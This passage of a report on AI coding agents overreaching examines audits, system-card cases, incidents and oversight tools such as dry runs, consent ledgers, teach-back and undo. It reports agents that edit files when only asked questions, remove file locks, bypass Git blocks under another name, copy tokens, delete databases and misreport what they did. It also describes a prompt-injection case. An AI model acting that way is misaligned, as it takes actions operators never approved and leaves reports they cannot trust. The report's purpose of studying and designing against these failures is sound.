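The program around the model made a larger difference. Across 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, with permission checks turned off by the researchers, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, another coding agent, which asks before continuing. The two programs differ in other ways too, so asking may not account for the whole gap. Asking didn't seem to keep the agent from finishing tasks. Across the three models, OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks and Claude Code completed 69.9%, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

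### Questions, locked files and lost instructions

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested what agents do when nobody has clearly given permission. Models often behave differently if they suspect a test, so Lim and Neo started from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each one partway through and had another model play the user and supply the results of commands for up to three more exchanges. A judging model couldn't reliably tell the continuations from the real sessions. Using three situations and three models, they ran 900 audits.

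In one situation where the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When a user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek replied that it was fully feasible and already implemented. Some of the changes affected only comments or documentation, but an agent that changes files in response to questions might delete backups when a user asks why they are still kept.

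In another scenario, the agent needed to change a file that turned out to be read-only. The models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. In one of these sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra found a deliberate lock on the file, removed it, made its edit and never told the user about the lock. It described the removal as a routine permission repair, so someone reading the log might have thought it was fixing a fault.

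A file may be read-only by mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with an explicit project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek never broke the rule, but Kimi K3 broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. Overall, the explicit rule helped a lot, as a clear statement did in the study by Qu and colleagues.

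Most of the overreach in these audits was mild, and none of the three situations involved a deletion. Lim and Neo also didn't test any Claude models, even though the original sessions all came from Claude Code.

Developers report similar behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about new models' abilities and risks. Lim and Neo quote several. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had bypassed a block on Git commands by giving Git another name. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine so that it could restart a stalled job, although the user had asked it only to keep the job alive. These are single cases, so they aren't evidence of how often agents do this. In both, the agent had permission to pursue a goal and acted as if that covered any step needed to reach it.

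An agent can act without approval even when its instructions are clear. In February 2026, an AI agent deleted a user's inbox even though the user had explicitly told it to confirm first.

The harness does not enforce an instruction in the conversation to confirm every deletion, and the instruction can also drop out of the model's context. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may cut parts of a conversation that is too long for the model to process, and that the user may not know which parts remain in context. An operator who wants to confirm every deletion therefore needs a rule in the harness as well as a request in the conversation.

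### Comply, ask once more or decline

When an operator has overruled an agent's advice and seems to have approved a destructive command, the agent could run the command, ask once more, stating the command's scope, or decline.

The best argument for complying is that the decision belongs to the operator, who has already heard and rejected one objection. Unnecessary questions also use up people's attention, and if approvals don't settle anything, operators will look for a mode in which the agent stops asking.

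In the DataTalks.Club case, running the command meant deleting the course platform, though Grigorev's expertise gave the agent some reason to trust him.

But running the command may not have complied with Grigorev's instructions. By his account, he had also told the agent to leave production alone and to show him a list before deleting anything. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, overrides or makes irrelevant. Grigorev's later permission to remove duplicates through Terraform did none of these on its face. To follow all of his instructions, the agent would have had to check whether the command would leave production alone, and then show him the list.

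Asking again works best when the question includes new information. Grigorev's agent could have run `terraform plan -destroy` and then told him that the destroy command would delete the DataTalks.Club database, which he had said not to touch. That would have given him the fact he was missing and respected his earlier decision, without repeating the advice to keep the projects separate. He would very likely have stopped the command, as he had stopped the faulty deployment.

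Asking for approval helps only if the agent has first checked what the action will affect. If Claude Code had asked "Shall I destroy the duplicates with Terraform?" without looking at the state file, the question would have contained the same mistake. Grigorev would probably have said yes, and asking "Are you sure?" would have been no better.

Declining is easiest to defend when the loss would be permanent and would fall on people who haven't agreed to it, like the students whose homework was in the database. Declining doesn't depend on an operator reading carefully at eleven at night, and it restricts the operator little, since they can still run the command themselves.

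That step might have been enough for Grigorev, because Terraform's confirmation prompt would have made him pause unless he had switched it off. Auto mode applies a version of this policy by blocking `terraform destroy` by default.

An agent that always refuses destructive commands will block many that the operator wants. For example, people use `terraform destroy` to remove test systems that cost money every hour. A refusal can also delay an urgent deletion. Operators who meet too many refusals may switch to bypass mode and lose the protection altogether.

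Invented numbers can help compare asking with declining. Suppose one in 200 approvals of a destructive command is a mistake, and each mistake destroys 200 hours of work. Complying then loses an average of 60 minutes of work per approval. Say a question takes half a minute, and declining takes ten minutes because the operator has to do the deletion by hand. Assume, generously, that declining prevents every mistake.

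*saved by asking = share of mistakes the operator catches × 60 minutes − 0.5 minutes*

*saved by declining = 60 minutes − 10 minutes = 50 minutes*

If operators catch 13.6% of the mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, asking saves about 7.7 minutes per approval. This is better than complying, even though operators miss most of the mistakes, but much worse than declining. Asking is better than declining only if operators catch more than about 84% of the mistakes. That threshold depends on the invented figures, and if declining took 40 minutes, it would be about 34%.

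Whether an agent should ask or decline depends largely on how much better people do when the question names the scope. For routine edits, where mistakes are easy to fix, even a question that takes half a minute isn't worth asking.

An agent can decide case by case whether to comply, ask or decline. It can comply if the operator has already named what the command will delete and nothing has changed since. If the operator has approved only a goal, or an earlier instruction seems to conflict with the command, the agent should check the scope and ask once. If the operator then confirms that they mean to delete those items, a further objection would only repeat what they know. Declining makes most sense when the agent can't find out what the command will delete, because it then can't ask a useful question.

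## Showing the consequences before asking for approval

A permission prompt usually leaves the operator to work out what a command will delete. Software can do much of this work in advance, though people don't always make better decisions when they see the results.

### What prompts leave out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected its 290 reports from public sources dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, an agent had done harm or someone had shown how to make one do harm. Overwritten files made up 44% of these cases, deleted files 39% and leaked secrets 17%. Among the reports that made the outcome clear, 40% described losses that were at least partly permanent.

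The agents often didn't detect what they had done either. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and then reported no problems.

Human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Most involved users who had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files, which the researchers call uninformative approval.

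Some of these commands are too short to show the operator what they will do. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Others are too long to read easily. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, changed "hello" to "replaced" and then searched for the result. Codex could have described the change in one line.

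People chose to publish these reports, so 31 in 290 isn't an estimate of how often uninformative prompts cause damage. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers reviewed its work.

### Holding changes back for review

As a remedy, the same researchers propose YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. If the agent deletes a file, the file disappears from the agent's view, but the real copy stays in place. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of everything the agent created, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to apply those changes. The agent can't apply them itself.

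YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command did, so the agent can undo it if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The prompt names the file, such as a private key. This is easier for the user to judge than the command that tried to open the file.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude Code detected the damage and reversed it in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the job. In one of these, a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. Claude Code noted the deletion but treated it as normal for a deployment.

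Those three sets of changes were still waiting for the user's review, so the researchers count them as correctable. But a program played the user, so these tests don't show whether a person would have spotted the missing source code in the list.

YoloFS would have helped Grigorev only indirectly, because it protects files on a computer and couldn't have held back a deletion in Amazon's cloud. It would still have recorded that unpacking the archive replaced the Terraform state file. The agent would have seen that record straight away, but Grigorev would normally have seen it only at the end of the session, after the database was deleted.

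### Dry runs

A dry run shows what a command would do without making its effects permanent. Some tools have one built in, such as `terraform plan -destroy`, which uses Terraform's records to list what would be destroyed. Most commands don't have one, so another program has to test them somewhere safe.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that shows users the consequences of an action before asking for approval. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to remove temporary build files and rebuild the project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this command deletes only a folder of temporary files, but in another, with a different settings file, it deletes the source code and the project's history.

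Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, disconnects the workspace from the network and runs the command. It records which files the command read and changed and what the command tried to connect to, then condenses this into a short report. A second AI model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

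To test Caper, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that used the same request and command.

| What the reviewing model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Those, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
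| Those, plus the effects seen in the dry run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the dry run, the model could prevent harm only by treating every command as suspect. Predictions helped it stop even more of the dangerous commands but left it just as uncertain about the harmless ones. Wu and colleagues replaced the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper, keeping the same model to make the decisions. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

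These results are about an AI reviewer. The report should also help people, because a person reading `make clean && make` has the same problem as the model, but nobody has yet tested Caper with human reviewers.

A dry run can mislead because it shows only one execution. A script may behave differently at the end of the month, or an attacker may write it to do nothing harmful when it detects a test. Caper also can't reverse effects outside the workspace, so it disconnects the network. If an agent ran `terraform destroy` in Caper, the command would fail to reach Amazon, and the report would show an attempted connection but not the database that the command would have deleted.

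Terraform's dry run would list that database but not its automated backups, which are deleted with it, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Grigorev could have seen the database on an accurate list and still believed that last night's backup would survive.

### Before-and-after comparisons

A list of deleted files misses a file that still exists but has lost its contents. In one of Caper's tests, a deployment tool replaced a source file with a single comment. Caper caught this by comparing the file before and after the command and showing the changed lines. When Wu and colleagues removed these lines from the reports, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. For damage hidden in compiled programs, which are hard to inspect, the share rose from 4.2% to 20.8%.

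Comparisons are less informative when the program can't read a file's contents. Another command in the tests deleted three tables from a database stored as one file. Caper could report only that the file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. That was enough for the reviewing model to block the command, but a person would want to know which tables were deleted. If the command had also added new data, the file might not have shrunk.

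Who sees the comparison also matters. When Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks, the agent that had proposed each command saw the changes and decided whether to undo them. It undid changes in 66 runs. In the other 36 it undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm. The agent used a different model from the one in YoloFS's own tests, and neither set of tests included the final human review. Still, an agent that has already judged a command to be right may treat evidence of damage as evidence that the command worked.

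### Counts

A count takes almost no time to read, and it can reveal a mistake even to someone who doesn't know what each item is. Grigorev caught the faulty deployment this way.

But a count might not have stopped the deletion. The duplicates were copies of the course platform's own resources, so there would have been about as many duplicates as originals. "This will delete 95 resources" could have matched the number Grigorev expected even if all 95 were the wrong ones.

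Counts also depend on the unit. Terraform counts a database and a firewall rule as one resource each. For DataTalks.Club, "1 database" and "1,943,200 student answers" would both have been true, but only the second conveys what the students stood to lose.

The largest changes can also be reported in the least detail. Caper's reports are meant to stay under 4 KB. When one gets too long, Caper groups items by folder, then replaces them with counts. This makes sense for a thousand temporary files, but the count could hide an irreplaceable file among them.

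### Where the data came from

Sometimes an action looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened several steps earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

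Hossain and colleagues' system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, traces the file's history. A recorder outside the agent logs what the agent actually does and ignores its descriptions of its own work. Whenever the agent writes a file using other files, the new file inherits all of their sources:

*sources of the new file ⊇ sources of file 1 ∪ sources of file 2 ∪ …*

The symbol ⊇ means that the left side contains everything on the right, and ∪ combines the lists. The rule includes too much by design. A file that contains only totals still has the invoice rows among its sources, so a trace alone doesn't prove that the agent copied those rows.

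A trace can also miss violations. In a separate test without participants, the ledger's software checked 120 actions that broke a user's limits. It flagged 107, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When the researchers hid part of the activity record, the software found 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when it had the full record.

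The same method could connect a deletion to its cause. In Grigorev's case, it could have linked `terraform destroy` to the state file, and the state file to the archive from his old computer.

### One plain sentence

The ledger also turns the trace into a short statement just above the approve and deny buttons. In the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't include whether this is allowed, so the reviewer has to compare it with the user's original instruction at the top of the screen.

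A sentence like this is convenient, but if the software has traced the file wrongly, the reviewer gets a false statement worded clearly and confidently. Hossain and colleagues recognize that this could cause the automation bias they want to prevent, so they link each statement to the recorded events behind it and mark where evidence is missing. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when the sentence is wrong.

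### How people decided with the ledger

Hossain and colleagues tested the display with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, for a total of 960. The requests involved email and calendars, shared documents, or purchasing. Half of them broke a limit that the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action;
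- a detailed prompt that added the exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient;
- a log that added the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order of time;
- the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

| | Conventional prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
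| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

People became somewhat more cautious as they saw more, but they also got better at telling harmless requests from unsafe ones. They approved the harmless requests more often, by 36.7 percentage points with the conventional prompt and 61.6 points with the ledger.

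Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which organized the same facts differently.

That last difference could be due to chance. Participants gave 39 unsafe approvals with the log and 29 with the ledger, a difference of about half an approval per person. Each group had only 20 people, and a careless person is likely to give several unsafe approvals. Two participants who approved everything would together have added 12 unsafe approvals, more than the difference between the groups.

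Hossain and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis and estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger might be much better than the log or slightly worse. The gain in comprehension is uncertain for the same reason. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

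The ledger made no difference when violations passed through several intermediate files. People approved seven of 30 such violations with either display. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events.

Half the requests were unsafe, which probably made people more alert than they would be at work. Even with the conventional prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

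The split also makes the ledger's drawbacks look small. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and people decide as they did in the study. Compared with the conventional prompt, the ledger would prevent about three more unsafe actions, but people would wrongly refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. That could be worthwhile if all 1,000 requests were permanent deletions, but it wouldn't be for running tests and editing files. An operator would do better to see the full display only before destructive actions.

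### Deciding about consequences in advance

People could avoid many of these decisions by setting rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 35 of its 113 participants. Each of the 35 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They then supervised the same simulated day as the participants who approved every action one by one.

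The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the agent's unrequested actions, by 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 29 of the 35 about deletion. They were therefore still prompted about most of the unrequested actions, and they approved 66.8% of these, while people without rules had approved 40.3%. When the agent asked to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 17 of the 29 people with an "ask" rule agreed, compared with 12 of the 34 without rules.

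Part of this gap could exist because anyone who chose "never" didn't see prompts for that kind of action, which may have left the more willing participants to answer them. But this can't explain the overall result. Counting automatic decisions too, 60.4% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules.

The prompts described each action in the same words for both groups, so the display didn't cause the difference. People may have relaxed because they thought their rules had already dealt with the risk, or they may have seen the prompt as a formality they had asked for. The results don't show whether either explanation is right. Participants in every group felt highly in control, so an operator's sense of control isn't a good guide to whether a permission system is protecting them.

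The author also recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, which weakens the random assignment. Among participants who joined before that, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

"Never" rules are stricter, but they also blocked 11 actions that the task required. A rule that covers all deletions applies equally to a duplicate and a live database. Software also has to identify which tools delete things. In a separate test, a language model sorted tools by their names, descriptions and input formats, and a "never" rule based on its labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

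### Faster checks and false confidence

People can find a display easier to use and still make the same mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. In an early trial, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two.

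The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and links led to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company reviewed answers, half of which were wrong, using this display for some and the original log for others.

When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. They judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published figures imply that participants caught no more mistakes with the new display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the improvement came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one.

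The new display made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

The green ticks may be part of the explanation. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the participant saw a tick. This made the mistake easier to read and made it look as though somebody had checked it. The ledger avoids this problem by recording what the agent does. Hossain and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log.

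Doing more checking doesn't guarantee a better check either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more faults on some than on others. An operator could likewise scroll through a list of resources and feel reassured without having looked for the production database.

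### A better prompt for the DataTalks.Club deletion

According to Grigorev, the agent sent a message before the deletion that started with "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." The agent went on to argue for using Terraform but didn't name anything the command would delete.

A better message could read as follows, with N and M standing for numbers that Grigorev doesn't report:

> **This will delete the live DataTalks.Club course platform.** `terraform destroy` will delete all N resources in the current state file, including the platform's database, private network, server cluster and load balancers. Only M of them are duplicates from tonight. You may not be able to get the database back, because AWS will delete its automatic backups too and there is no manual snapshot. AWS Support might be able to recover it within six days. The state file was replaced this evening with the one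 from the archive on your old computer. You asked the agent to delete only the new resources and leave production alone. Earlier, you also chose to share one Terraform setup, although the agent advised keeping the projects separate. Neither decision approved this deletion. Terraform made this list one minute ago. You can view the full list, cancel, or delete all N resources.

The scope would come from `terraform plan -destroy`, but someone would still have to match Terraform's resource names to the course platform. If the agent guessed at the match, the first line could be as wrong as its original message, so the operator needs access to the full list.

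AWS lets anyone deleting a database choose whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups, so the agent has to check both settings before it can warn about backups. It also has to look for manual snapshots, which survive a deletion. Grigorev found no snapshots in his console afterwards, so he probably had no manual ones.

Even then, it may be unclear whether a deletion can be undone. One AWS page states that no one can recover the deleted backups, while another recommends contacting support immediately because recovery might be possible for up to six days. Grigorev did get his data back, so the warning "This cannot be undone" would have been false in his case, but he would have been unwise to rely on possible recovery when approving the deletion.

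The earlier advice comes near the end because it matters least to the decision. It is included so that neither Grigorev nor anyone reading the log later mistakes his choice about shared infrastructure for consent to the deletion. If it came first, he might think the whole message just repeated that objection and skip the rest.

However, better wording would have helped little in the skip-permissions mode that Grigorev described to Rootly, because the message would have scrolled past while the agent deleted the platform. The message is useful only if the harness holds the command until he answers.

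## Checking the approver's understanding and keeping actions reversible

An operator can approve a deletion without reading the accurate list of its effects on the screen. Asking "Do you understand?" won't reveal this, because people often misjudge their own understanding. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study in Romania, found a gap between how well people thought they understood medical consent information and how well they did on a test. A harness can instead ask for a response that is hard to give without understanding the effects. It can also make the deletion reversible, so that a mistaken approval does less damage.

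### Typing a name

Some programs require the user to type the name of a project or database before deleting it. This only proves that the user can copy a word, but the choice of word can still matter. Terraform's confirmation prompt requires the same word, "yes", whatever the command will delete. If Grigorev had needed to type "DataTalks.Club", he would very likely have stopped.

The interface designer Aza Raskin doubts that typed confirmations work. The online game Guild Wars makes players type a character's name before deleting it. In List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, Raskin argues that this draws players' attention to the typing and away from whether they want to lose the character. He accepts that the extra effort matters little when deletions are rare. But an operator who deletes things every day could type or paste the name out of habit, just as they might click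 a button. An agent that controls the terminal could also type the name itself, so the confirmation request has to appear somewhere the agent can't answer it.

The method is common, but no published trial appears to have measured how many mistaken deletions it prevents.

### Forced delays and cognitive forcing

A delay before the operator can approve might help if they use the time to think, but it doesn't prove that they did. Researchers call designs meant to prompt this thinking "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision.

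In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 participants. People saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or click a button to see it.

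When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people who worked without the AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy.

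Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so their study is not evidence that a delay works better than the other two. Their delay also came before the suggestion, when participants could study the picture and form their own view. A countdown that starts after the agent has made its argument comes too late for that, and the operator can spend it in another window. At a hundred prompts a day, a 30-second countdown would also take up 50 minutes.

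People handled wrong suggestions better with the designs they liked and trusted less, which is a problem for a product whose users can turn the prompts off. The designs were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Other studies give mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tried giving people only part of an explanation, so they would have to work out the rest. In experiments with 264 and 210 participants, people given partial explanations relied on wrong suggestions less than people given none, but more than people given full ones. Operators probably shouldn't have to guess at facts that the harness could show them.

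### Questions about scope

A harness could ask the operator "Which live systems will this command affect?" and compare the answer with a list of what the command will delete. A correct answer counts as tested understanding, the strongest of the three grades of evidence. The harness should ask before it shows the list, because otherwise the operator can copy the answer.

The choice of question matters. Grigorev might have correctly guessed how many resources the command would delete, but he wouldn't have named the course platform. If the right answer is nearly always "none", operators will learn to type it out of habit. If the harness offers four options, someone who hasn't read anything will pass a quarter of the time by guessing.

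Before accepting an approval, a harness could use questions like those Hossain and colleagues used to measure comprehension in their research. It is uncertain whether this would prevent mistakes, and the closest experiment is about writing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people five tasks, each with an AI system's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback on the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

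People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than the "what if" group but not significantly fewer than the people who got no questions. Doing both exercises didn't help significantly either. But participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a designer who relied on user feedback could choose the less effective check.

### Saying it back

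Doctors and nurses sometimes check a patient's understanding with teach-back. The clinician explains something, asks the patient to repeat it in their own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. In *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022) advise starting with a remark like "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

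An agent could similarly say, "Before I run this, please tell me what you expect it to delete, so I can check my description." Grigorev would presumably have answered "the duplicates", which the list from `terraform plan -destroy` would have contradicted.

The medical evidence for teach-back is encouraging but weak. One meta-analysis that Seely and colleagues reviewed found that teach-back at discharge reduced hospital readmissions within 30 days by 45%, but it included few trials and had a high rate of selection bias. Two studies of heart-failure patients found no link between teach-back and fewer readmissions. In one, patients knew more immediately after teach-back, but the benefit shrank after they left hospital. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a more recent meta-analysis of adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge. The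 evidence in that meta-analysis was of low or very low certainty, partly because the studies used teach-back in different ways.

There is less evidence about consent to surgery. In *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022) had people act out a consent conversation for a gallbladder operation. Teach-back improved comprehension without making the conversation much longer.

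Many of these studies measured whether patients remembered more or stayed healthier. For an operator, teach-back only has to expose a misunderstanding before the command runs, so it doesn't matter if the operator forgets the answer a week later. However, no published trial appears to have tested teach-back before an AI agent's action.

Clinicians often skip teach-back. In a 2019 study, medical residents thought they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5%. Training raised actual use to 53%. A harness would prompt the operator every time, but an operator in a hurry could paste the same answer each time. Someone or something also has to judge the answer. A language model might accept "yes, the old stuff", much as Anthropic's automated reviewer found consent without checking what it covered. A program that checks the answer for specific names and numbers would be safer.

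### A second approver

If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch

*1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25.4%*

Two approvers would probably catch fewer mistakes than if they checked independently, because a misleading prompt can fool both of them and each may assume that the other has checked. Both may also approve out of habit, so two approvals don't show that either person checked the action. The second approver would be more useful if they read the list of deletions without the agent's argument for them.

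*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests a second review for consequential actions and recommends choosing overseers who don't personally benefit from the work they approve. It argues for these measures without testing them. A second review takes another person's time, and the facts can change before the answer comes, as they did while Alice waited for approval of her firewall rule.

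### Test prompts

They also propose planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's work to see whether the overseer notices. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers worked similarly. A company could do the same during ordinary work by showing an occasional dangerous command that won't run even if the operator approves it. If the operator misses it, the company could offer a break, a change of task or more training.

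A test prompt measures the operator's attention at that moment but doesn't show whether they understood the next real command. It also takes many tests to learn much about one person. Someone who catches all five test prompts in a month may seem reliable, but an operator who catches only 55% of them in the long run would do this about once in 20 months.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews. Operators may also start working towards the test score, for example by learning what the planted commands look like and watching only for those. They might approve a real dangerous command, mistaking it for another test.

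### When to ask

Every check takes time, so a harness needs a rule for when to ask. Asking is worthwhile if

*p × c × L > k*

where *p* is the chance that the action is unwanted, *c* is the chance that asking catches it, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *k* is the cost of asking.

Suppose one in 1,000 proposed deletions is unwanted, and each unwanted deletion costs $100,000. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, asking for approval saves $13.60 per deletion on average. At a catch rate of 50%, it saves $50. If an operator's time costs $100 an hour, a prompt that takes 30 seconds costs about 83 cents, so the harness should ask. If one in 100 file edits is unwanted and each costs $50 to repair, the same prompt saves about 7 cents at the 13.6% catch rate and isn't worth showing.

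The rule also helps choose between checks. A five-minute teach-back costs about $7.50 more than the 30-second prompt. For the $100,000 deletion, the teach-back is worth the extra time if it raises the catch rate by more than 7.5 percentage points. An increase that large seems achievable, but nobody has measured it.

The chance *p* that an action is unwanted is hard to estimate. An agent that has mistaken production for a set of duplicates will think its command is safe, so its confidence is a poor guide. Designers could instead set *p* for each type of action based on past mistakes.

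The catch rate also depends on how often the harness asks. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, asking would be worth $5 instead of $13.60. Unnecessary prompts may make the necessary ones less useful, and *k* should include this loss. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. The rule supports this because those actions have a high *L* or *p*.

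### Undo instead of a warning

The other approach is to reduce the loss from a mistaken approval. Jef Raskin, who created Apple's Macintosh project, argued for this in his book *The Humane Interface*, according to Salon's *Undo me!* (2000). His argument is that people form habits whether they want to or not. Someone who sees "Are you sure?" after every deletion soon clicks OK automatically, so the box slows down intended deletions without preventing mistaken ones.

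A designer could prevent the habit by changing the task each time. But Brown University's *Jef Raskin The Humane Interface*, a set of course notes on the book, explains that this annoys users and distracts them from what they were trying to do. Raskin preferred to let the computer carry out the command and make it easy to undo.

A Salon writer lost the minutes of a board meeting stored on his Palm Pilot, a handheld computer. When asked to send a colleague a copy, he meant to choose "Beam Memo" but chose "Delete Memo" by mistake. Expecting a question about beaming the memo, he misread the confirmation box and clicked OK. The device's undo command didn't work for deleted memos.

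Reducing the loss can help far more than improving the prompt. Suppose the $100,000 deletion becomes one that someone can reverse for $100 if they notice it in time. Leaving aside the cost of the prompts, the average losses are:

| Safeguard | Average loss per proposed deletion |
|---|---|
| None | $100.00 |
| Prompt with a 13.6% catch rate | $86.40 |
| Prompt with a 50% catch rate | $50.00 |
| Undo, if someone notices 90% of mistakes in time | $10.09 |
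| Undo, if someone notices every mistake in time | $0.10 |

Even Anthropic's testers refused some dangerous commands, so Platt goes too far in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* by calling confirmation boxes completely ineffective. A prompt can also be worth keeping alongside undo. If people notice 90% of mistakes in time to undo them, a prompt that catches 13.6% of mistakes still saves about $1.37 per deletion, more than the 83 cents it costs. If they notice every mistake in time, the prompt saves only about a cent, so the harness should delete without asking.

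### The PocketOS deletion

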